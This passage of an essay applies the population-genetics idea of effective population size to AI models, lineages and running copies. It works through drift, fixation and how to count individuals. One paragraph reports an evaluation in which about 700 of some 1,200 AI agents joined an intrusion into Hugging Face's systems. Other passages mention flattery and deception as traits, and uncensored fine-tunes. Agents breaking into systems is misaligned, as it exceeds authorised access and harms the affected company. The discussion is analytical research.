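# The effective population size of AI systems when a few models run as many copies

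## Background: copies, lineages and the role of chance in evolution

Effective population size is a concept from population genetics, the study of how the shares of inherited types in a population change over time. It is roughly the size of an idealised population in which chance would affect those shares as strongly as it does in the real one. Researchers have begun to describe AI systems with the same mathematics, which includes a population size, N. It is hard to say what N should be for AI. If four models serve an entire market and a million copies of them are running at a given moment, N could be either four or a million.

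Published work differs on what counts as an individual and a population. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that benefit people. They define an individual as a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and treat each family of such copies as a continuum, which amounts to an infinite population. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a whole trained model as the organism and a finite set of model families as the population.

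The number of copies can be large. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report of roughly 10,000 agents running at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That estimate measures output in human equivalents rather than counting copies, but it suggests that candidate values for N may differ widely.

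### Instances, derivatives and lineages

The Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newer model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot started with K3's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds) and trained them further.

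Kimi K3 is the base model here, meaning that it was trained from scratch and other models descend from it. K3.1 Pro is a derivative. Derivatives also include quantized versions, which store the same weights at lower precision; adapters, which add a small set of new weights to the old ones; and merges, which combine the weights of several models. K3 and everything descended from it form a lineage, whose members share inherited weights or a training recipe. The round of training and deployment that led from K3 to K3.1 Pro is a cycle, the nearest thing AI models have to a generation. This cycle took about three months, and Lo and Zhao say that cycles usually take some months to a year. An instance is one running copy of a model. When ten thousand people use K3.1 Pro at once, the instances serving them have identical weights and differ only in the text they are processing.

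### When a set of AI systems evolves

A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. The members don't have to reproduce sexually or be alive.

The coding model Composer 2 illustrates all three conditions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how its maker, Cursor, chose a starting model. The team ran internal tests of coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, and predicting the company's own code. Based on these tests, as well as running costs and speed, the team selected Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. K2.5 therefore gained a descendant that the other candidates did not. The team then trained K2.5's weights further, first on text that was mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so the descendant inherited a great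 deal from its parent but also differed from it.

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor made its successor, Composer 2.5, by going back to the weights of Kimi K2.5 and applying the Composer 2 recipe again. The two Composers are therefore siblings by weights, although Composer 2.5 inherited its recipe from Composer 2.

Larger samples also show inheritance. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on the public repository Hugging Face and compared their metadata, such as licence, language and task. Models of one family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two fine-tuned siblings had more in common, on average, than a parent and its child, whereas copying with a few random errors would make parent and child more alike. Laufer and colleagues infer that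 models change quickly and in consistent directions, for instance towards being English-only. Metadata are a poor substitute for genes, and people enter some of them by hand, so the finding is better evidence about how developers modify and label models than about the weights themselves.

How far the analogy holds is disputed. Dalla Riva treats weight changes within a single training run as development, like the growth of an embryo, and looks for evolution only between whole models. He assumes that the better a model performs in use, the more often developers copy, retain or build on it. He thinks his full set of assumptions is more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets, where engineers can change the objective itself and a model's success may depend on which other models are already common.

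In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Boudry objected in a published commentary that they overstate how near a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they maintain that even breeding can go wrong, since breeders judge complex systems by outward behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. This disagreement has limited bearing on the size of N, because a breeder's choices change the shares of types just as a wild environment does, and chance affects the outcome in both cases.

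### Selection and drift

Each type's share of a population changes through selection and drift. Selection is the change that occurs because some types are better than others at getting copied. Drift is the change that occurs because chance affects which individuals reproduce.

Suppose one of four models on the market is unusually cautious with medical questions. If developers build their next models on the other three because customers find the caution tiresome, selection has removed the cautious type. If the type disappears because its maker goes bankrupt over a bad property deal, the loss is drift, because the model's caution had nothing to do with it. The effects of such accidents nearly cancel out among a million individuals with separate fortunes, but among four, one accident can reduce a type's share from a quarter to zero.

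Geneticists call it fixation when one type has replaced all others. A finite population that gains no new types always reaches fixation eventually, even if the types are equally good.

Two standard models combine selection and drift. Both give each individual a fitness, which here means its relative chance of being the one that reproduces.

The Wright–Fisher process replaces the whole population at once. Each of the N members of the new generation is a copy of a parent drawn at random from the old one, with odds proportional to fitness, and the same parent can be drawn more than once. If a population of four has two individuals of each of two equally fit types, the split is still two and two after one generation with probability 3/8, and one type has vanished with probability 1/8. In a population of a million that starts half and half, each type's share typically changes by about a twentieth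 of a percentage point in one generation.

Dalla Riva ran a Wright–Fisher process on populations of very small language models. Selection lowered the population's average risk, as it should, weakly but persistently over the generations. In 96% of cases, the scatter around that trend fell inside the 95% band that Wright–Fisher sampling predicts. The experiment was built on the Wright–Fisher rule, so this result confirms that the arithmetic works for neural networks but does not show whether commercial models reproduce in anything like this way.

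The Moran process replaces one individual at a time. In the version described in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004), one individual reproduces at each step, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Its identical offspring replaces an individual picked at random, so the population size N never changes. Suppose three ordinary individuals have fitness 1 and a single variant has fitness 0.9. In one step, the variant gains a second copy with probability 0.17 and disappears with probability 0.19; otherwise the numbers stay the same. The variant's lower fitness therefore has only a small effect over a single step.

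For an infinite population the usual tool is the replicator equation, in which there is no chance at all. If x_i is the share of type i, f_i its fitness and φ the average fitness of the population, then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − φ).

In this equation, the growth rate of a type's share, divided by the share itself, equals the type's fitness minus the average fitness. Types above the average gain share, types below it lose share, and if all types are equally fit, their shares never change. The equation does not include N. A variant with fitness 0.9 among others with fitness 1 can only shrink, and one with fitness 1.1 can only grow.

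### What N does to a variant's chances

In a finite population the same variants have chances instead of certainties. Let a single individual with constant relative fitness r appear among N − 1 others with fitness 1. For the Moran process, Taylor and colleagues give the probability that its descendants eventually take over the whole population as

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

A neutral variant, with r = 1, takes over with probability 1/N. Compared with this benchmark, selection favours a variant's takeover if its probability of taking over, ρ, is above 1/N, and opposes it if ρ is below 1/N.

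| Population size N | r = 0.9 | r = 1 (neutral) | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^−6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^−47 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

With N = 4, the three columns are close together. A variant that reproduces 10% less readily than its competitors still takes over about one time in five, only slightly less often than a variant with no handicap. With N = 1,000, it practically never does, because it needs far more lucky steps. Each time the variant's number of copies changes, the odds are ten to nine that the number falls. At those odds, it can fairly easily get the three more gains than losses it needs to take over a population of four, but not the 999 more it needs in a population of 1,000.

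The better variant's chance of taking over, by contrast, drops from 0.29 to 0.09 as N grows and then stays there. This is because the variant is most at risk at the start, when there are only a few copies and a short run of bad luck can wipe out all of them. Once it is common, it is unlikely to be lost, whatever the size of the population. Even in a very large population, a single individual with a 10% advantage is lost about nine times in ten, whereas under the replicator equation the same type grows from any positive share.

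As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when the advantage or disadvantage is well above 1/N. For N = 4 that threshold is 25%, so chance outweighs a difference of 10%. For N = 1,000 the threshold is 0.1%.

The table is not quite a fair comparison for the puzzle of the four models, since a single newcomer makes up a quarter of a population of four but only a thousandth of a population of a thousand. For a type that starts with i individuals, the numerator of the formula becomes 1 − 1/r^i. Suppose one of the four models accounts for a quarter of the million running copies and has a trait that lowers its rate of copying by 10%. If it is counted as one individual in four, it takes over with probability 0.21, as before, but if it is counted as 250,000 individuals in a million, the probability has more than 34,000 zeros after the decimal point. If the trait raises the rate by 10% instead,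 the probabilities are 0.29 and nearly 1.

The two calculations use the same market and starting share but lead to opposite conclusions about a harmful trait, such as a tendency to deceive users. If customers and developers mildly but steadily disfavour the trait, that is enough to eliminate it when N is a million but helps very little when N is four.

The larger figure relies on the strong assumption that chance affects each of the million copies independently. Lo and Zhao point out that the instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. If a developer has to withdraw a model because of a flaw, that single chance event removes all 250,000 of its copies, yet such an event is almost impossible under the formula with N = 1,000,000.

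## What effective population size means: the variance, inbreeding and coalescent definitions

Population geneticists met the same difficulty with animals. The American geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced effective population size in 1931, knew that a few parents often leave most of the offspring, so a plain count overstates the number of individuals that chance affects independently. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his cases, a horse breed with nearly 700 animals. Wright calculated that its effective size was only about two dozen, mainly because a few stallions had fathered so many of the foals.

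The count of nearly 700 is the census size, and the two dozen is the effective size, Ne. Ne is the size of an idealised population, usually a Wright–Fisher population, in which chance is as strong as in the real one. The strength of chance can mean several things, such as how much the shares of types fluctuate or how soon everyone is related. Ne therefore has more than one definition, a point Charlesworth (2009) credits to James Crow. Crow distinguished two of them, the inbreeding and variance effective sizes, in 1954, and his 1970 textbook with Motoo Kimura gives formulas for both.

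The definitions below are for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. Much of the literature concerns diploid animals and plants, which carry two, so its formulas have extra factors of 2 and 4. A model fine-tuned from one earlier model is closer to the haploid case because it has a single parent, like a haploid bacterium.

### Three quantities to match

The variance effective size matches the random change in a type's share. If a type has share p in a Wright–Fisher population of size N, and no advantage or disadvantage, the change in its share over one generation, Δp, averages zero and has variance p(1 − p)/N. For a real population, one puts in the actual variance and solves for the size:

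Ne = p(1 − p) / Var(Δp).

Suppose a type has half of a market and its share typically moves by five percentage points per cycle, for reasons unrelated to how good it is. The variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, so Ne is 0.25/0.0025 = 100. The census size is not part of the calculation, so the answer is 100 whether a thousand copies are running or a million.

The inbreeding effective size is about shared parents. In a Wright–Fisher population, two members of the new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N: whichever parent the first one has, the second has one chance in N of having it too. If the probability in a real population is P, then

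Ne = 1/P.

AI models do not mate, so they can't be inbred in the ordinary sense. P still matters because two models with the same parent may both have its flaws.

The coalescent effective size is based on tracing ancestry back over many generations. An individual's ancestors form a line of descent, and two lines coalesce when they meet in a common ancestor. In a Wright–Fisher population, two lines meet with probability 1/N in each generation, so the average wait is N generations. With k lines, any of k(k − 1)/2 pairs could meet first, so the average wait for the first meeting is N divided by the number of pairs. The lines of four sampled individuals take an average of N/6 generations to merge into three, N/3 more to merge into two, and N more to merge into one, or 1.5N in total.

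When N is large, this process has a standard mathematical form called Kingman's coalescent. Many other populations produce family trees of the same form, except that lines meet faster or slower by some constant factor c. Sjödin, Kaj and colleagues (2005), in *On the meaning and existence of an effective population size*, define the coalescent effective size for these populations as

Ne = N/c.

If ancestral lines meet ten times as fast as they would in a Wright–Fisher population of a million, Ne is 100,000. A fourth definition, the eigenvalue effective size, is the size of the Wright–Fisher population that would lose diversity at the same long-run rate. In a Wright–Fisher population of size N, the probability that two random individuals differ in type falls by a fraction 1/N per generation.

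### Unequal numbers of offspring

In many real populations some parents leave far more offspring than others. The effect on Ne follows from counting pairs. Let N parents have N offspring between them, so that the mean is one per parent, and let σ² be the variance in the number of offspring. The new generation contains N(N − 1) ordered pairs of individuals. A parent with k offspring accounts for k(k − 1) pairs that share a parent. The average of k² is σ² + 1, so the average of k(k − 1) is σ², and all N parents together account for Nσ² such pairs. The probability that two individuals share a parent is therefore

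P = Nσ² / (N(N − 1)) = σ²/(N − 1),

and the inbreeding effective size is

Ne = (N − 1)/σ².

The variance effective size is the same. Suppose that m of the N parents belong to a type that does not affect how many offspring they leave. The type's count in the next generation is the sum of m offspring numbers, each with variance σ². The offspring numbers of all N parents must add up to N, so an extra offspring for one parent means one fewer among the rest, and the covariance between any two parents' numbers is −σ²/(N − 1). Adding the variances and covariances gives the count a variance of m(N − m)σ²/(N − 1). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the type's share, p(1 − p)σ²/(N − 1), where p = m/N. This is the same variance as in a Wright–Fisher population of size (N − 1)/σ².

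If one of ten models has five successors, five have one each, and four have none, the variance in the number of successors is 2, so Ne is 9/2 = 4.5. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 10 of the 45 possible pairs of successors share a parent, or 1 in 4.5. Six models left successors, which is more than Ne because one of the six produced half of the successors. Describing Ne as the number of parents that reproduce, as people sometimes do, would therefore overstate it here.

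In a Wright–Fisher population, σ² is 1 − 1/N and the formula returns N. If offspring numbers vary less than this, Ne is larger than the census size. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) cites a comparison across species in which Ne/N ranged from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito. In the extreme case, every parent leaves exactly one offspring, so σ² is zero and Ne is infinite. This could plausibly happen with AI. If four developers each replace their own model with one successor every cycle, and no developer enters or leaves, the shares of inherited types among the four models never change by chance, even though N is only four.

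Unequal offspring numbers can result from luck or from unequal odds. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives each parent a weight for its chance of being picked. With a mean of one offspring, his formula gives an expected variance of about 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If half the parents are three times as likely to be picked as the other half, CV² is 0.25 and Ne is about 0.8N. Reducing Ne by orders of magnitude takes much greater inequality, such as one base model with thousands of derivatives.

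Chance deaths also reduce Ne more when relatives tend to die together. Waples gives the example of siblings in a nest, which a predator can eat all at once. Each sibling's survival is random but not independent of the others', which raises the variance in offspring number, σ². Withdrawing a flawed model has a similar effect because it removes all the model's copies together.

### The Moran process and partial replacement

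In the Moran process, a generation takes N steps. If all types are equally fit, then in each step a type with share p gains one individual with probability p(1 − p) and loses one with the same probability. The variance of the change in its share is 2p(1 − p)/N² per step, or about 2p(1 − p)/N per generation. That is twice the Wright–Fisher value, so Ne is about N/2.

The offspring formula explains the factor of two. All parents in a Wright–Fisher population live for one generation, whereas in the Moran process some individuals die almost at once and others live long and reproduce repeatedly. Individuals still average one offspring over a lifetime, but the variance is about 2 instead of 1.

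AI markets probably lie between these two cases, since developers neither replace all their models on one day nor take strict turns. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, studied a population in which a fixed fraction u is replaced at each step. For large N they found

Ne = N/(2 − u),

with the same result for the variance, eigenvalue and coalescent definitions. Replacing half the population at each step gives two thirds of N. So for a given census size, the timing of replacements changes Ne by a factor of two at most, which is small beside the gap between four and a million.

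Alexandre and colleagues also derived the probability that a type takes over the population when it starts with share x and has a small advantage s (negative for a disadvantage). Written with Ne, their result is

(1 − e^(−2·Ne·s·x)) / (1 − e^(−2·Ne·s)).

A type therefore has the same chance of taking over in two populations with different census sizes but the same Ne, provided that its starting share and advantage are the same. Suppose a type starts with a quarter of the population and has a 1% disadvantage. Its probability of taking over is 0.10 if Ne is 100, but only about 3 × 10^−7 if Ne is 1,000. With no disadvantage, it would be 0.25 in both cases. The rule of thumb for when selection outweighs chance should therefore use 1/Ne instead of 1/N.

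### Populations that change in size

When the census size changes from one generation to the next, chance is strongest in the smallest generations. In a Wright–Fisher population with sizes N₁ to N_t over t generations, two lines of descent meet with probability 1/N₁ in one generation, 1/N₂ in another, and so on. Averaging these probabilities gives

1/Ne = (1/t)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_t),

which makes Ne the harmonic mean of the sizes. Waples works through a series of 200, 100, 30, 400 and 1,000 individuals. The ordinary mean is 346, but the harmonic mean is 96. The single generation of 30 accounts for almost two thirds of the sum on the right-hand side.

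Deffner and colleagues compare a constant population of 500 with a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 for one generation, ten generations ago. The larger population's effective size is only about 92. If newcomers copy a cultural trait at random from the previous generation, except for one in ten who invents a new variant, the population of 500 should hold about 223 variants and the population of 1,000 about 41. They add that culture might recover from a crash much faster than genes do. This would also apply to AI if developers add new variants quickly.

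Comparing the harmonic mean of Ne with the arithmetic mean of census size can give a misleading ratio. In an example from Waples, Ne is 40% of the census size in every generation. The harmonic mean of Ne is 39 and the arithmetic mean of census size is 346, which gives a ratio of 0.11 instead of 0.4. Waples recommends using the same kind of mean for both numbers.

### A crash or an expansion separates the definitions

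The variance and inbreeding sizes match when the population size is constant, but they can differ greatly when it changes between parents and offspring. Deffner and colleagues illustrate this with two parents of different types who have many offspring. The table gives numbers for their example and for the opposite case. Both assume that each offspring's parent is drawn at random and that each type starts at 50%.

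| Parents → offspring | Chance that two offspring share a parent | Inbreeding Ne | Typical change in a type's share | Variance Ne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1,000 (expansion) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 1,000 → 1,000 (constant) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 1,000 → 10 (crash) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 16 points | 10 |

Under random reproduction, the inbreeding size equals the number of parents and the variance size equals the number of offspring. Both are correct, because the first measures shared ancestry and the second measures random change in each type's share of the population. Suppose that developers make 1,000 derivatives from two base models, choosing the base by a coin toss each time. Two derivatives picked at random have an even chance of sharing a base and its flaws, so the inbreeding size is two. The variance size is 1,000, and each base model will almost certainly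 end up with close to half of the derivatives because that many separate coin tosses average out.

### When a coalescent size exists

The expansion is also a problem for the coalescent definition. If the population stays at 1,000 after the expansion, lines of descent traced backwards rarely meet until they reach the two founders, where they all merge into at most two lines. No constant-size Wright–Fisher population would produce such a tree.

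Sjödin and colleagues worked out when a population of changing size has a coalescent effective size (Ne). They compared how fast the size changes with how fast lines of descent meet. If the size changes many times before two lines meet, the changes average out and Ne is the harmonic mean of the sizes. If the size changes so slowly that all the lines have met before the first change, Ne is the current size. If both happen at about the same speed, there is no coalescent Ne, because the rate at which lines meet keeps changing going back in time.

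Sjödin and colleagues tested this by simulating populations that switched at random between two sizes, such as 1,000 and 10,000. From each run they sampled up to 60 individuals and calculated a statistic that is close to zero if the population size has been constant. When the chance of a switch was above about 1 in 100 per generation, the samples looked as if the size had been constant at the harmonic mean, about 1,800. The samples also looked consistent with a constant size when the chance was below about 1 in 100,000. Between these rates, the statistic departed from its expected value, and more strongly when the larger size was 100,000. They conclude that a coalescent Ne is a safe assumption if the rates of size change and coalescence differ by a factor of ten or more. A similar condition applies to subdivided populations, with migration in place of size changes.

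Wakeley and Sargsyan (2009), in *Extensions of the coalescent effective population size*, thought these conditions were too strict. They proposed dropping the requirement that Ne be proportional to the actual population size. They also noted that even when no coalescent Ne exists mathematically, there may not be enough genetic data to detect the departure from Kingman's coalescent.

A population of four models is likely to fall into the middle range, because two lines of descent would take about four cycles on average to meet, and the number of competing models can easily change in that time. The theory also assumes a large population. Charlesworth says that Ne gives the rate of drift only approximately, when 1/N² is negligible beside 1/N, and often only after enough time has passed. For N = 4, 1/N² is a quarter of 1/N. He recommends exact calculations for very small populations or short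 periods, and the history of large language models is a short period by this standard.

### Which size answers which question

Sjödin and colleagues think the coalescent size most deserves to be called "the" effective size, because a population that has one behaves like a Wright–Fisher population in every respect that a genetic sample can reveal. A population with an inbreeding size may match a Wright–Fisher population only in its inbreeding. Waples, who writes for conservation managers, finds the coalescent size less relevant to their work because it reflects the long history behind present diversity. Managers need to know what will happen next, so he prefers sizes measured over one recent generation. Forecasting AI systems is more like the managers' problem. The variance size is the natural choice for predicting whether a harmful trait will spread or vanish by chance in the next few cycles.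 The inbreeding size is better for estimating how likely two deployed models are to have inherited the same flaw.

Waples recommends the inbreeding size for most practical work, partly because the variance size depends on when one counts the offspring. If a fish lays a million eggs and a biologist counts the young before most die, the variance size can be far too large. Someone could make the same mistake by counting every derivative uploaded to a public repository, including those that nobody runs or builds on.

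Two traits in the same population can also have different effective sizes. Deffner and colleagues stress this for culture, where people may learn one skill from their parents and another from a single famous teacher. Composer 2.5 is similar, since its weights came from Kimi K2.5 and its training recipe from Composer 2. If many developers adopted one published recipe but started from different base models, traits that depend on the recipe would have a much smaller Ne than traits that depend on the weights. An effective size therefore describes a particular quantity in a particular population. Mergeay and colleagues complain that even specialists get confused when authors write "effective population size" without saying which effective size they mean.

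Calculating any of these sizes requires deciding what counts as an individual. Biologists face a mild version of this choice. Waples counts only adults, and notes that including the young can greatly change the ratio of Ne to N in species that mature late or lose most of their young. With AI systems, the choice affects how common a trait is in the population. Suppose that one of four models runs 70% of all copies and is the only one with a certain trait. If its developer withdraws it, the trait's share falls from 70% to zero when the individuals are copies, but from 25% to zero when they are models.

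## Which unit to count: running copies, fine-tuned variants, base models or developers

The individual in a population of AI systems could be a running copy, a fine-tuned variant, a base model or a developer. A suitable unit carries the heritable trait in question, and people copy or drop it as a whole. Its fate is also at least partly independent of the fates of other units, because the formulas for drift treat every individual as a separate draw.

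### The answer depends on the trait

Suppose a model picked up a tendency to flatter users when its developer first trained it. Somebody later fine-tunes a version that answers requests the original refuses. The developer also requires outside testers to examine every model before release. The table applies the tests to each of these traits.

| Unit | Flattery from the original training | Fine-tuned readiness to answer | Company's testing rule |
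|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Carries it, but shares its fate with other copies | Carries it, but shares its fate with other copies | Does not carry it |
| Derivative | Carries it, but shares much of its fate with relatives | Passes all three tests | Does not carry it |
| Base model | Passes all three tests | Does not carry it | Does not carry it |
| Developer | May own models with and without it | May own models with and without it | Passes all three tests |

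A running copy is a poor unit to count as an individual. When a copy that flatters its user disappears at the end of a conversation, flattery stays as common as before, because the provider starts the next copy from the same weights. For traits in the weights, copies with different prompts are not different individuals either. Dalla Riva shows that the situations a model can tell apart depend only on its weights, so a prompt can select among those distinctions but not add to them.

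Counting base models would hide competition between variants that differ in how readily they answer requests. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 7.52 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and 1.73 million for one of its derivatives, labelled "Uncensored". Both belong to the same lineage, so if users move from the original to the derivative, readiness to answer spreads while the lineage's share stays the same.

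The testing rule belongs to the company and is not stored in any model's weights. The company applies it even to base models that it trains from scratch, but an outsider who fine-tunes the company's open weights does not inherit it. Safety rules like this one disappear when a company repeals them or closes, and they can spread when other companies imitate them. Dalla Riva describes the similar spread of training methods between laboratories as horizontal transfer, the biologists' term for inheritance from something other than a parent.

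How independent an instance is also depends on who runs it. A provider can withdraw every copy on its own servers at once, but nobody can recall open weights from private computers. If thousands of owners decide separately whether to keep a model, their copies are much closer to being individuals, although a flaw in the weights would still affect all of them. If an instance learns a habit from another and stores it in its own memory, the unit that carries the habit is the instance.

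Some traits pass from one model to the next through training data. Gilestro (2026) studies models that learn from the output of earlier models in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. In his basic model, the individuals are training samples, and the traits are pieces of knowledge or types of behaviour that the samples contain. If a new model learns from 200 samples of its parent's output, N is 200, however many copies of the parent are running. The diversity of what the models know then falls by an average of 1/200 per generation, as in a Wright–Fisher population of that size.

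Gilestro's simulations matched this rate to within 0.5%, but real networks deviated from it. Networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image-generating network lost variety faster because it favoured the most common items. So even when the unit is clear, the count may need correcting for how the model learns.

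### Stems and clones

Botanists have a similar problem when they count plants that copy themselves. An aspen can send up new stems from its roots, and each stem looks like a separate tree. Botanists call a single stem a ramet, and all the stems that descend from one seed a genet. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has roughly 47,000 stems but is one genet.

Stems are the right unit to count for estimating how much wood or shade the grove provides, but the chance that the species will lose a rare gene is better estimated by counting genets, since the stems of one genet all have the gene or all lack it, apart from new mutations. A storm that fells a tenth of Pando's 47,000 stems does not remove any gene from the species, but a disease to which its genotype is susceptible could threaten all of them.

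The running copies of one released model correspond to the stems of one genet. A lineage is less uniform, because developers deliberately change its weights, whereas an aspen's stems differ only by occasional mutations. A lineage can still be treated as a genet for traits that survive fine-tuning, but each released model within it is a better match for a genet when fine-tuning easily removes the trait.

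### Computing power as the individual

Lo and Zhao count units of computing power, so they do not have to choose between counting copies and counting models. A model that needs ten times as much computing power as their reference model counts as ten individuals. An individual's offspring are the units of computing power that its earnings buy in the next cycle.

Measuring population by computing power puts models of different sizes on one scale, and lineages do compete for computing power. It is also easier to estimate than the number of running copies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If electrical power is a fair stand-in for computing power, OpenAI's population grew more than ninefold in two years. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the growth was probably larger.

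But by Lo and Zhao's count, the population can also grow when nobody has copied anything. If a provider replaces its model with one that needs twice the computing power to serve the same number of conversations, its population doubles. If it then switches to a quantized version of the new model that needs half as much, the population returns to its old size, even though the users are the same and the weights are nearly the same.

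The best objection is that the individuals being counted may not act independently. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual chooses separately between helping people and using its resources to replicate. Lo and Zhao note that this fits separately deployed copies of the reference model best, and is only an approximation when one large model spans several individuals. The chips running such a model produce a single answer together, so they cannot make separate choices.

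Separately deployed copies may also act together. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. It would be a strange coincidence for hundreds of agents to break into the same company independently, although the number alone does not prove coordination, since 1,200 independent agents that were each 58% likely to join would produce about the same total. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage act as one, and a mixture of behaviours within the lineage no longer benefits it. Computing power is the same whether the copies act independently or as one, so it cannot be used to determine how many independent choices there are.

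Lo and Zhao instead count modified models or agents as offspring in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper that compares how fast AI adapts under different kinds of evolution. This makes sense because adaptation depends on new variants, and a company can double its computing power without producing any.

### How many there are

No public source gives the total number of running instances. The 10,000 OpenAI agents mentioned earlier were working on a single problem, and most larger figures are estimates of what hardware could support. For example, a comment on the LessWrong post *counting agis* quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is a projection for a future system, so it should not be used as today's N.

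Public models are easier to count. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million on its platform in 2025, and its counter showed 3,192,960 by late October 2026. Many of these are derivatives of a few base models. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report, Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives.

Most public models have few users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese news report, cites Hugging Face figures for July 2026, when the platform had 2.96 million models. Of these, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times since their release, while about 44,000 (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

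People who follow the field closely work with much shorter lists. Lambert and Brand (2026) base their study of adoption on about 1,500 "mainline" open models, which they regard as the foundation of the rest. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open models that its editors think matter, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. The number of open models is therefore about 3 million, 44,000, 1,500 or 800, depending on the threshold for inclusion.

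The number of frontier developers also depends on the threshold for how far a frontier model may trail the best one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a capability ranking of 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four open. These eight models came from at most eight developers, and the threshold determines whether those who made the open models count. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

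### The effective number of lineages

Counting each model once gives a model with a hundred users the same weight as one with a hundred million. Forest geneticists deal with the same inequality in seed orchards, plantations that produce seed for new forests. An orchard may hold a thousand trees, all grafted from twenty selected trees. It produces so many seeds that chance differences in which ones form hardly affect the mix of genes. The diversity of the crop depends instead on how many of the twenty clones contribute to it, and how equally.

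Let p_i be the share of the seed that comes from clone i. If the clones are unrelated and not inbred, the effective number of clones is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²).

If clone i produces a share p_i of the seed, two seeds picked at random both come from clone i with probability p_i². Summing p_i² over all clones gives the probability that the two seeds come from the same clone, and the effective number of clones is the reciprocal of that sum. If k clones contribute equally, the probability is 1/k and the effective number is k. If one of twenty clones produces half the seed and the others share the rest equally, the effective number is 3.8.

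The same formula gives the effective number of lineages in an AI market, with each lineage's share of running copies in place of a clone's share of seed. Suppose eight lineages have shares of 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1%. The squares of these shares add to 0.256, so the effective number is 1/0.256, or about 3.9. Two running copies picked at random belong to the same lineage about as often as they would in a market of four equal lineages.

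Suppose five developers own these lineages. The largest developer has the lineages with 40% and 8%, the second has those with 25% and 5%, and the smallest has those with 2% and 1%. The other two have one lineage each, with 15% and 4%. The developers' shares are then 48, 30, 15, 4 and 3%, the squares add up to 0.345, and the effective number of developers is 2.9. This is the relevant figure if a bankruptcy or a change of company policy would affect all of a developer's lineages. For a flaw in the weights of one lineage, the relevant figure is the effective number of lineages, which is 3.9.

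Small lineages barely affect the effective number. If a thousand tiny lineages replaced the one with a 1% share, the plain count would rise from 8 to 1,007, but the effective number would still be 3.9. The measure is therefore robust when nobody knows how many obscure models exist. It is unsuitable for questions about rare traits, though, because all thousand of those lineages could vanish with almost no effect on the number.

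The choice of how to measure each lineage's share matters much more. Suppose each copy in the largest lineage needs four times as much computing power as any other copy. If share is measured by computing power, as Lo and Zhao would do, this lineage has 73% of the market instead of 40%, and the effective number of lineages falls from 3.9 to 1.8.

Relatedness between lineages also lowers the effective number. Forest geneticists account for this by including pairs of related clones in the sum. The same can be done for AI lineages by adding 2·p_i·p_j·r_ij for each pair, where r_ij is the probability that copies from lineages i and j inherited the trait in question from the same source. If the developer of the second-largest lineage trained it largely on output from the largest, r might be 0.5. The sum would then rise from 0.256 to 0.356, and the eight lineages would count as 2.8 unrelated ones.

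If the lineages are the parents and the running copies are their offspring, the effective number of lineages equals the inbreeding effective size. The variance effective size can be quite different. If the eight lineages kept the same shares in every cycle, the variance effective size would be infinite, as in the earlier case of four developers who each replace their own model, but the effective number of lineages would still be 3.9.

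### Shares of downloads

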